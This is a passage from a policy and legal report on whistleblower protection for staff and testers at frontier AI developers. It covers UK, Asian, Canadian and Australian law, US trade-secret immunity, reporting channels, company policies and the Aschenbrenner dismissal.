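- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
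- danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

Since April 2026 the list has also included sexual harassment, according to Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026).

A worker who reports a danger does not have to name a law or estimate casualties, and the people at risk may be strangers in another country. As in Ireland, the danger has to be likely, but the injury does not. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as "probable", so a warning about a rare catastrophe would probably fail if the injury itself had to be likely. People who live below a cracked dam are in danger today even if the dam will probably last the year. A tester could make the same argument about a model with a 1% chance of enabling a massacre, though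 a tribunal might find the risk too remote to count as a danger.

A UK whistleblower's disclosure must contain enough facts to tend to show the wrongdoing or danger, the Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018). "This model is unsafe" would probably fail that test, but a note of which safeguards failed and what the model then produced should pass.

Parliament added the public-interest test in 2013 to keep out private grievances, but the test is not very demanding. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), a director of an estate agency complained that false accounts were reducing the commission of about 100 managers, including his own. The Court of Appeal held that his personal stake did not rule out a public interest. Tribunals consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, which interests are at stake, how serious it is and who is responsible, according to Stephenson Harwood's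 *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026). A warning about mass harm would easily pass the test. The 2013 reform also dropped the requirement of good faith, although a tribunal can cut compensation by up to a quarter if the worker acted in bad faith.

### Who can receive the report

The conditions become stricter as the report moves further from the employer.

| Recipient | What the worker needs besides a qualifying disclosure |
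|---|---|
| Employer or legal adviser | Nothing more |
| A "prescribed person", meaning a body on an official list | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that body's remit |
| Anyone else, including the press | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no motive of personal gain, and a choice that was reasonable in the circumstances. She must also have reported to her employer or a prescribed person already, or have reason to fear retaliation or the loss of evidence |
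| Anyone else, if the matter is exceptionally serious | The same belief, motive and reasonableness, but no earlier report |

The official list has more than 90 names, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026), but none of them is responsible for frontier AI. A bank employee can go to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which received 333 whistleblowing reports between April and June 2026. The FCA took significant action in 14% of the cases it closed in that period, according to Akin's *UK Whistleblowing Update* (2026). An AI tester would most naturally go to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, but AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

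Other bodies on the list might serve as substitutes. The Information Commissioner takes reports about personal data. The Health and Safety Executive and local councils cover dangers to the public from work activities, and councils normally inspect offices. An AI tester in an office near King's Cross might therefore be able to claim protection for sending her results to Camden Council, though the council would lack the expertise to act on them. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for matters within another listed body's remit.

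Ministers could fill this gap without an Act of Parliament by using an order to add a body to the list. AISI has the staff to understand a report, but developers might become less willing to give it early access to their models if it also collected complaints from their employees. The Committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with power to delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. That regulator would be a better recipient of reports because it could act on them.

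British law protects some people who go to the press. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, spoke to the BBC about the department's handling of the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. According to Protect's *Public Office Accountability Report Stage Briefing* (2026), she did so because she did not trust the department to investigate and had nowhere outside the civil service to report her concerns. A tribunal found that removing her security clearance was unlawful retaliation. An AI tester could argue, as Stewart did, that it was reasonable to go elsewhere because there was no official recipient.

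An 1892 Act also makes it a crime to punish someone for giving evidence to a parliamentary committee, unless the evidence was given in bad faith. Former employees of frontier developers told the Committee this autumn about contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from speaking. A current employee who gave evidence could rely on the Act.

### Contractors, job applicants and directors

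UK whistleblowing law covers employees, agency workers, trainees and many freelancers who do the work personally, but not the genuinely self-employed, volunteers or trustees, according to the CIPD, the professional body for human resources. A red-teamer who runs her own business and sells testing services to several developers may have no protection.

The law protects job applicants only if they apply for certain posts in the National Health Service. If a tester reports one AI company and a second company refuses to hire her because of it, she has no whistleblowing claim against the second. This gap matters because the field has so few employers. She could still sue the first company if it gave her a bad reference in retaliation for her report, because the Court of Appeal extended protection to former workers in 2006.

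The law also does not protect non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board to question its managers. Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) calls this odd because scrutiny is their job. At an AI developer, they may be the only outsiders who see the safety reports before a release.

### Contracts and compensation

Section 43J of the Act makes any contract term void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, but sets no penalty for writing such a term. The Google DeepMind agreement that bans criticism for life lacked an exemption for these disclosures, according to Andreas Kirsch, one of the two researchers who publicised it. He says he raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and nothing changed, IBTimes UK reports.

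Recent reforms of nondisclosure agreements do not help someone who wants to talk about a dangerous model. Since October 2025, an agreement cannot stop a victim of crime from telling the police, a lawyer or certain support services. The Employment Rights Act 2025 voids any term that silences workers about harassment or discrimination, but ministers have to bring that part into force, so a lawyer should check whether they have. The government planned a consultation on nondisclosure agreements for summer 2026, according to Grant Thornton's *The evolving role of whistleblowing*.

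A dismissed whistleblower needs no minimum length of service to bring a claim, and the usual limit on compensation, at most a year's pay, does not apply. This matters a lot to someone paid mostly in shares. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld an award of about £1.7 million against two directors personally for removing an oil company's chief executive because of his disclosures.

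Winning is harder in Britain than in California. An employee who claims unfair dismissal must show that her report was the only or principal reason for it. If a tribunal decided that a tester's report accounted for a third of the company's decision and her missed deadlines for the rest, her unfair dismissal claim would fail, although the report would be a contributing factor in California. A claim like Osipov's, against the individuals responsible, has an easier test, under which the report need only have had more than a trivial influence. Each side also normally pays its own lawyers, so a tester who wins may still spend a large part of her award on legal fees.

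### The 2026 consultation

Ministers accept that the law has problems. In November 2025 the employment minister Kate Dearden told Parliament that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended", as Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2025) records. On 12 October 2026 the government opened a consultation, which closes on 8 January 2027. Several of its ideas would affect AI staff:

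- **AI risks.** It asks whether the categories of wrongdoing capture AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure.
- **Reports to regulators.** Workers might no longer need to believe that their information is substantially true.
- **Internal channels.** Private employers with 50 or more staff might have to set up procedures for handling reports and follow up on what they receive. Most have no such duty now.
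- **Urgent pay orders.** Dismissed whistleblowers can ask a tribunal to keep their pay going until the hearing, but only within seven days. The limit might rise to 14.
- **Self-employed people.** The government thinks some of them have a stronger case for protection than volunteers do.

A separate consultation proposes presuming that people are workers unless the company proves otherwise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government Publishes Consultations On Whistleblowing And Employment Status* (2026). That might help freelance testers more than a change to whistleblower law would.

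The question about AI risks addresses a smaller gap than the lack of a suitable recipient. The existing danger category already covers a model that could help someone kill people. A new category would help with concerns that lack an obvious victim, such as poor protection of a model's weights against theft, but a worker with either concern would still have nowhere official to send it.

Campaigners propose a broader reform, an Office of the Whistleblower that would protect whistleblowers and manage their cases. Members of Parliament introduced bills for such an independent body in 2020, 2021 and December 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026). The government is consulting on the idea but says it does not think such a body is necessary. It prefers an AI-assisted tool that would help people find the right prescribed person, but this would not help where no prescribed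 person covers the concern. An Office could at least take the report and press a department to respond, although it would need its own technical staff or AISI's help to judge a claim about a model.

There is little sign yet of protections specific to AI. On the day the consultation opened, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers to "listen when your scientists warn of serious dangers" (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*). In the same announcement, the government promised only to look at how companies might report incidents and near misses. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). The Committee's November report lists insufficient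 protection for whistleblowers as the last of ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards. At the end of that month, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four safeguards for frontier AI, which did not include whistleblower protection.

### The colleague in London

The engineer's colleague in London does not need to name a law that the release would break. She can reasonably believe that the model endangers people, and her few test runs are information rather than opinion, even though they are weak evidence.

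She is protected as soon as she tells her manager. She should do this in a dated email, even though he has already seen the results, because having already reported it herself makes it easier to justify going outside the company. If the parent company in San Francisco is responsible for the release, she can report to it as well.

AISI would be the most sensible place for her to report outside the company, though the law would treat it like any other unlisted body. She would have to believe that her information was substantially true and show that approaching AISI was reasonable. Showing this should not be hard, since AISI is part of the government, understands the evidence and has reason to keep it secret. She could also go to a journalist if the danger was exceptionally serious, which the engineer in San Francisco cannot safely do. But a tribunal would ask why she had not tried AISI first,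 and publishing details of how to defeat the safeguards would count heavily against her.

If the UK subsidiary of an American AI developer dismissed an employee for whistleblowing, she would have a week to apply for an order that kept her pay going. She could claim for lost shares without a cap, though she might have to pursue the American parent for them. A contractor in London hired through a staffing agency would have similar protection and could usually claim against both the developer and the agency.

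### Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia

Of these four countries, only Australia protects private-sector staff generally when they report a danger that breaks no law.

| Country | Does general law protect a private employee who reports a lawful danger? | Can she go to the press? |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Yes | Yes, if it is reasonable |
| Australia | Yes, at most companies | Only after reporting to a regulator |
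| Japan | No | For listed offences, under strict conditions |
| South Korea | No | No |
| Canada | No | No |

Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act covers offences under about 500 listed laws. The AI law that Japan passed in 2025 has no penalties, so breaking it is not an offence that a worker can report under the Act. Amendments that took effect on 1 December 2026 strengthened the Act by extending it to freelancers and presuming that a dismissal within a year of a report is retaliation. A manager who dismisses a whistleblower for reporting can go to prison for up to six months, and the company can be fined up to ¥30 million, or roughly $200,000. The amendments also forbid employers to try to identify a whistleblower without good reason, which SB 53 does not do explicitly.

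South Korea also protects people who report breaches of several hundred listed laws, but the protection covers anyone who reports, not only workers. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and places safety duties on developers of the largest models. A tester can safely report a breach of those duties only if the Act is on the list, so a lawyer should check the current version.

Canada has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. Its Criminal Code makes it a crime to punish an employee for reporting an offence to law enforcement, with up to five years in prison, but this does not cover an employee who tells only her manager. Federal public servants have much better protection, including for reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to life, health or safety (almost the same phrase as in American law), but this protection does not extend to employees of private AI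 developers. A proposed AI statute would have created new legal duties, and so new violations for staff to report, but it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

Australia's Corporations Act protects officers, employees, suppliers and suppliers' staff, so it covers a contract tester. These people may report misconduct or an "improper state of affairs", and the Act expressly includes conduct that represents a danger to the public. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which enforces the Act, says in its guidance that a significant risk to public safety can qualify even if no law has been broken. The tester could report to the Commission, a senior manager or the company's auditor. In an emergency she could also go to a journalist or a member of parliament, but only if she had already reported to a regulator and warned it in writing that she would do so. As with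 the British list of prescribed persons, she would have no expert to report to, because the Commission regulates companies and financial markets and has no particular knowledge of AI. The latest Australian proposal, a draft bill, would strengthen protection in the public sector. The Attorney-General's Department's *Published responses* records 16 submissions to a consultation on the bill in September 2025.

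## Choosing who receives reports and building the channels

Britain and Australia protect a tester who reports a danger that breaks no law, but neither has designated a recipient who understands AI models. A useful recipient has to understand the evidence and be able to make a developer act on it. No public body in the United States can clearly do both, so drafters of a US law have to name several recipients and require them to work together.

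### Who could receive a report

| Recipient | What it can understand | What it can compel | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The tests and their context | Changes to the team's own work, seldom a delay to the release | Has often approved the decision already |
| Board committee | What staff explain to it | A halt to the release, if the board backs it | Meets rarely and hears mostly from executives |
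| Labour agency | Dismissals and working conditions | Back pay or reinstatement, under some statutes | Deals with the retaliation and leaves the danger alone |
| Attorney general | Evidence of lawbreaking | Documents, court orders and penalties | Needs a violation |
| Emergency agency | Disasters and how to respond to them | Very little from a developer | Usually hears after the harm |
| Technical AI body | Test results in detail | Nothing in Britain; access, withdrawal and fines in the EU | May depend on developers' goodwill |
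| Member of Congress | Whatever the member's staff can follow | Nothing alone, though a committee can issue subpoenas | Moves slowly and cannot stop a release |
| Press | Depends on the reporter | Nothing | Seldom covered by the law, and cannot undo publication |

The press has no formal powers, yet it got one of the fastest results so far. OpenAI dropped its nondisparagement clauses within a week of Vox's first report. Readers could easily understand a threat to take away equity, and OpenAI could fix the problem by rewriting a form. A filter that stops too few questions about nerve agents is much harder to explain to the public, and publishing the evidence might help someone get past it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, describes the press as their last resort and says almost all of them had already tried an official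 channel.

A law needs both a labour agency to handle retaliation complaints and a technical body to receive safety evidence. If it names only a labour agency, an engineer can complain about her dismissal but has nowhere to send her test results. The EU Directive helps people who report to the wrong office by requiring an authority that cannot deal with a report to pass it securely to one that can, and to tell the whistleblower.

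### What a working channel needs

A worker should be able to report anonymously and still answer follow-up questions. Reporting platforms commonly give her a password so she can log in again from her own device. Otherwise, an investigator who needs to know which prompts she used cannot ask her.

She also needs advice before she reports, because a report to the wrong recipient may not be protected. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) describes its services for AI insiders in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Its Contact Hub connects them with specialist nonprofits and lawyers who work for free, and its Defense Grants offer financial help. Third Opinion lets her put a question anonymously to independent experts, whom she helps to choose, without revealing confidential information. Without that information, the experts can check her reasoning but not her results. *Frontier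 AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and EU requirements for laboratory staff.

Someone who has tested models should then read the report. A lawyer can tell whether it alleges a violation, but a tester is needed to judge whether four successful attacks in five attempts are alarming or a fluke, and what further test would settle the question.

Deadlines for handling reports must be short enough for urgent dangers. The EU AI Office's seven working days just to acknowledge a report are too many if the model in question will be released within days. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an emergency line modelled on CRITIC, the US government's system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In 1979 any official could write a CRITIC message,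 but only the National Security Agency could send it on. An AI version would need a similar gatekeeper, or routine complaints would soon fill the emergency line.

The recipient must also be able to act on the report. Hastings-Woodhouse's government-run project would also have a dissent channel required to resolve concerns, not merely record them. A surrogate would argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. A private developer could copy this, although members of a small team might still recognise the dissenter.

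Finally, the recipient should tell the whistleblower what it did and publish yearly totals, because doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent in at least 40% of the 30 cases in Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026).

### New York's call for reports

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices that could put New Yorkers at risk. They can report anonymously through the whistleblower portal on her office's website, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The alert is addressed to any worker with inside knowledge and does not mention a specific company or investigation.

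James invited reports of unsafe conduct, but the powers she cited concern illegal conduct. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, they are the RAISE Act from January 2027, the state's SHIELD Act on data security, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and general authority to sue over violations of law. Her office may therefore have a case if a tester reports that a company's agents broke into someone else's computers, but it may have nothing to enforce if the report is that the company is lawfully releasing a model with alarming test results.

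New York's section 740 could protect her for either report, though usually only if she had gone to a supervisor first. An engineer in San Francisco who used the portal to report a danger that breaks no law would have to rely on anonymity, because SB 53 does not protect reports to another state's attorney general.

The alert may still improve conditions inside companies. The law firm advised developers to expect more whistleblowing, train managers not to retaliate, and check that their internal channels give staff a real way to raise concerns.

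### What the companies offer

The scores in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which appears to mark each policy out of 10. The institute campaigns on AI risk. The middle column shows what each company had made public by January 2026.

| Company | Published policy | Score, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy since October 2024, rewritten in January 2026 | 4.8 |
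| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its own safety framework, December 2025 | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | 4.9 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and a reporting line hosted outside the company | 2.2 |
| xAI | None | 1.0 |

The scores for the top three are too close to rank them, and they predate the current OpenAI and Anthropic policies. They also rest partly on what companies told the institute. Anthropic had described its policy's terms in a survey answer but had not yet published the policy, so it got full marks for the range of people it protects and zero for making the policy accessible.

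OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company report anonymously through an Integrity Line. The compliance team runs the line, whereas the earlier channel went through the legal team. Staff may also approach an outside authority, including Congress, without telling the company.

Under the policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30, but it sets no such deadlines for AI safety concerns. For safety concerns, compliance staff consult experts and may take the matter to senior leaders or a committee of the board, but OpenAI states that the process is "not considered a formal investigation". The review assesses whether the right people made the decision with enough information, so it may not help a tester whose managers understood her results and went ahead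 anyway.

AIWI calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public policy of any frontier developer, and finds that it at least partly meets 8 of AIWI's 13 earlier recommendations. AIWI credits OpenAI with the new deadlines without noting that they apply only to misconduct. But its main criticisms are sound. The policy provides no appeal and doesn't establish that the promise not to retaliate is legally enforceable. Outside the EU, it also doesn't require the company to get a whistleblower's consent before sharing her identity.

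The EU appendix suggests that someone may go public after reporting "internally and/or to a competent authority" without result. Under the Directive, an internal report alone is not normally enough, so an employee who relied on the "or" could lose her protection in a country that follows the Directive closely.

**Anthropic.** The published whistleblowing policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Other policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover other misconduct. Outside organisations that evaluate its models also seem able to use the channel. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer's behaviour. Anthropic has also promised to monitor how well the system works, which AIWI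 says no other frontier developer had done publicly.

A reporting channel tied to a safety framework covers less whenever the company loosens the framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest developers have weakened key commitments. Still, putting one named officer in charge goes further than most companies' frameworks do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on having an executive risk officer, and the median score was 0%. The study assessed only the commitments in the frameworks, so some companies may have such an officer without mentioning it.

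**Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.** None of these companies had published a whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, so a lawyer should check whether they have since. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it keeps its policy private because it applies only to xAI employees, which gives outside testers no reason to expect protection. Meta's reporting line may be sound, but its treatment of a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, could discourage staff from trusting it. After she published a book critical of Meta, the company enforced an arbitration clause that stopped her from promoting it. A British member of parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

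Outside reviewers could give staff another way to report concerns. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that independent firms check whether developers follow their own frameworks, partly by interviewing employees. Staff may tell a reviewer things they have kept from senior management, though some will censor themselves if they think their managers will find out.

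### Should staff have to report internally first?

Internal reports go to colleagues who know the model, can repeat a test the same afternoon, and can fix a fault without exposing any secrets. A company that hears about a problem early may avoid both a disaster and a scandal. Most people try reporting internally anyway, and AIWI cites a figure of 75% among successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021.

Reporting internally first carries a risk of retaliation. AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. Suppose this figure and the 75% who reported internally described the same 100 people, 20 of whom suffered retaliation. Then 19 of the 75 internal reporters would have suffered it, or about 25%, compared with one of the other 25, or 4%. The two figures describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different.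 Part of the gap exists because a company can hardly punish someone for a report it never learned about, which is itself a reason to let people go to an authority first.

The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group whose advice AIWI quotes, warns insiders that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and need not pass complaints to the government. Reporting internally can also alert the people responsible before an investigator has secured the evidence, and Dodd-Frank does not protect people who report only internally.

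A law should therefore protect internal reports fully but not require staff to report internally first. OpenAI's policy lets staff go straight to an authority, so a statute with that requirement would be stricter than the policy. Companies could still receive most reports by running channels that staff trust.

### A dedicated AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a single office to receive and investigate reports from the whole AI industry. Workers could report to it anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform. An advice body would help them work out whether they had reasonable grounds to report. The office would protect their identities from hackers. Public endorsements and compulsory staff training would make workers aware of the office. Beri and Baker also want the office to pay rewards.

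The critics' strongest practical point is about staffing. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and they estimate that 30 to 50 people sift them. That is about 500 to 830 tips per person a year, or at least two every working day. An AI office would receive far fewer, but checking one claim about a model could take days.

Beri and Baker designed the office to uncover breaches of AI regulations, so a danger that breaches none would fall outside its main purpose, even though that is where the engineer most needs help. Congress could close this gap by giving the office authority to receive danger reports, demand the test results behind them and refer urgent cases to a body that can delay a release. The office would need the referral power to stop a danger it had identified.

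The main objections are cost and timing. The SEC's whistleblower office is part of a regulator that already imposes penalties, but frontier AI has no such federal regulator. Beri and Baker themselves warn that companies might use a very generous programme as an argument against audits, and suggest introducing it gradually. A state could start sooner by adding a few technical staff to its attorney general's office.

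### Where the engineer's report stalls

Suppose the San Francisco engineer has three weeks before the release and her employer has copied OpenAI's policy.

She first reports through the anonymous line. Because she can't name a broken law or company rule, the compliance team treats her report as a safety concern, and no two-day deadline applies. The team consults experts, who probably work with her manager. They confirm that he saw the results and judged the safeguards adequate. Compliance could then close the review, because the right person made the decision with the relevant information. SB 53 entitles her to monthly updates, but the first might arrive nine days after the release.

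She could improve the report's chances by focusing it on what the review examines. If the executives who approved the release saw only her manager's summary and not the failed tests, they lacked information they needed, and compliance would have a reason to go to the board committee.

If she writes to California's attorney general instead, and SB 53 covers the danger, she is protected, and the office can investigate companies and sue them. But the lawyer handling her report will look for a violation, and she has none to report. The lawyer may forward the report to a federal agency, but SB 53 sets no deadline for that. If forwarding it takes two weeks, the agency has one week left to repeat the tests, and unless it has power over the release, it can only ask the company to wait.

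The contractor could use both routes and would face the same delays. He has much less legal protection if someone identifies him, so he should get advice before he writes to either.

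## Protecting trade secrets and security while allowing reports

Authorities need evidence to judge a warning about a model, and nearly all of that evidence belongs to the developer. Some of it would help a rival or an attacker. US law handles this conflict mainly through a federal immunity for people who disclose trade secrets in confidence, but Congress designed the immunity for reports of lawbreaking.

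### What a developer may keep secret

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) explains that information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, gains value from being secret, and its owner takes reasonable care to protect it. Model weights and training methods fit this definition. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards.

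Developers have reasons besides protecting trade secrets to keep security weaknesses and customers' data confidential. A prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard may have no commercial value, but people could use it to cause harm. Customers' conversations can contain medical or business details that the customers never agreed to make public.

Thieves do target AI developers. According to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to keep model weights from determined states without government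 help.

Companies can also claim trade secret protection for information that doesn't qualify. Katyal points out that outsiders cannot check whether something is a trade secret without seeing it, so companies' claims often go unchallenged. A list of safety tests that managers cancelled would be worth little to a rival, but a company might still mark it confidential.

### The immunity, step by step

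Under federal law, stealing trade secrets can bring up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, which few whistleblowers do. A lawsuit by the company is the more realistic threat. Section 1833(b) of title 18, which Congress added through the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, gives immunity from both. Its text, in govinfo's *Economic espionage*, sets these conditions for a report outside court:

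1. The whistleblower discloses the secret to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer.
2. She does so in confidence.
3. Her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The section also protects people who disclose trade secrets in court papers filed under seal. Someone who sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation can share the secret with their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as they file any document containing it under seal and don't otherwise disclose it without a court order.

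Employers must describe the immunity, or refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations, in any contract that governs confidential information. A company that omits this notice cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from the employee. For example, if a court finds that an employee's wilful and malicious disclosure cost a developer $1 million, it could add up to $2 million in exemplary damages, but only if the company had given her the notice.

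The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Before 2016 the law excused only reports to a government body with authority over the violation, but a whistleblower who writes to the wrong agency now keeps her immunity. The immunity does not apply if she sends the secret to a journalist, a private testing organisation or a foreign regulator such as the EU's AI Office.

The immunity applies only to liability under trade secret law. It does not stop the company from dismissing an employee, and the company could argue that it does not cover a claim for breach of a nondisclosure agreement. The employee may also have to prove that she meets the conditions. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had carried out boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case under the immunity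 because nobody had yet established what he had taken or how he meant to use it. The court ordered him to give up the documents.

### When the danger is lawful

Katyal considers the breadth of "suspected violation of law" the statute's main virtue, since the phrase could include unfair or deceptive practices under the Federal Trade Commission Act. A tester who suspects that a developer's safety claims mislead customers could give her results to an official.

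The immunity probably does not cover a tester who writes "this release breaks no law that I know of, but it could kill people." She therefore has a reason to allege a violation she does not believe in. She would do better to ask a lawyer whether the release breaks any law. Katyal expects employees to use lawyers this way, but the immunity still applies only if the tester suspects a violation.

SB 53 protects some reports of dangers that break no law, and it bars developers from using contracts to block those reports. But a company might argue that a state law cannot remove its federal right to sue over trade secrets. A court would probably hesitate to punish an employee for reporting confidentially to the state attorney general, though the employee would bear the risk that the court sided with the company.

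The main Senate bill, S. 1792, has a similar weakness. Gantt, a Harvard law student who supports the bill, notes that it protects someone who "lawfully provides" information. A company could argue that disclosing a trade secret about a danger that breaks no law is unlawful, because no immunity covers it. That would defeat the bill's protection in many of the cases where it is meant to go beyond existing law. Congress could fix this by stating that a protected disclosure never counts as misuse of a trade secret. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets already has a wider exception, for revealing "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" in the general public interest.

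### Taking documents

US whistleblower statutes rarely specify which files an employee may copy, so courts decide afterwards. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court listed six factors:

- how the employee obtained the documents;
- to whom she gave them;
- what they contained, including how relevant they were to her claim;
- why she handed them over;
- the scope of the employer's privacy policy;
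- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Niswander, a claims adjuster, lost her case because she had given her lawyers confidential customer files unrelated to her complaint about unequal pay.

The most relevant precedent for California is *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), from the federal appeals court that covers the state. Mary Cafasso, who suspected her employer of defrauding the government, copied almost 11 gigabytes of files. The court ruled for the company on its claim that she had breached her confidentiality agreement, calling her copying "vast and indiscriminate". It left open whether public policy might protect someone who took less, but said anyone claiming that protection would need to show why removing those particular documents was reasonably necessary.

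In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), New Jersey's Supreme Court distinguished between taking documents and using them. Joyce Quinlan, a human resources director, had copied about 1,800 pages for a sex discrimination case. The court ruled that the company could dismiss her for taking them, but not for her lawyer's use of one document while questioning a witness. It upheld a jury's verdict in her favour.

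A tester who copies the five test runs that support her warning is in a much stronger position than one who downloads the team's whole folder. Section 1833(b) does not excuse unlawful access, so she should not use a colleague's password. Often she need not copy anything, because she can give an agency each file's name, date and location. An agency with the power to demand documents can then obtain the files itself, though the company might delete them first.

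### Classified and export-controlled information

The trade secret immunity does not excuse the disclosure of classified information. A worker can share classified information only with someone who has the right security clearance and an official need to know, which usually rules out her own lawyer. Telling a journalist can be a crime, and the Espionage Act has no public-interest defence. A separate statute, section 3234 of title 50, protects staff of contractors to US intelligence agencies when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. The section gives them no right to sue, so they have to rely on the executive branch to enforce it.

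Secrecy law could apply to AI testers who have never worked for the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be restricted from the moment someone creates it. If a model produces a plausible weapon design during a test, the tester should ask a lawyer how to store the transcript before sending it to anyone. She can describe the problem without including the design.

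Export controls restrict who may receive certain technology. Under the Commerce Department's rules, sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and so is showing it to some foreign nationals inside the United States. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with the most computation. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so a lawyer should check the current list. Giving controlled files to a US agency within the country is normally lawful, but emailing them to someone in Dublin or Brussels might require a licence.

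### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the 2026 dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported the dismissals for The Information, wrote that it was unclear what the two had leaked.

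Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Patel that he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithms. He said that after a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members and received a formal warning from human resources. Months later, by his account, a company lawyer questioned him about his views and his team's loyalty. OpenAI then searched his digital records and found that he had shared a document about future safety measures with three outside researchers.

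He said that colleagues often asked outsiders for feedback in this way, and that he had removed a sensitive reference before sharing the document. When he pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential information, it pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. According to him, the company said it was dismissing him rather than giving him another warning because it had already warned him over the memo. It also accused him of being unforthcoming during the investigation.

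OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that "this did not lead to his separation", The Star reports. She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security and said the company had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined, according to The Blaze.

Aschenbrenner's version is much more detailed, but it comes from one side of the dispute, and OpenAI provided no documents with its denial. The dates are also hard to reconcile. The New York Times linked his memo to the early 2023 breach, which OpenAI says happened before he joined, but he described an incident that came after the memo. The Times and Aschenbrenner may be describing different incidents.

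Under S. 1792, the memo would probably count as a protected report of a security vulnerability, because board members can act on it. The document he sent to outside researchers would not be protected. If both contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him for the document alone. His best evidence would be examples of colleagues who had shared similar documents and kept their jobs.

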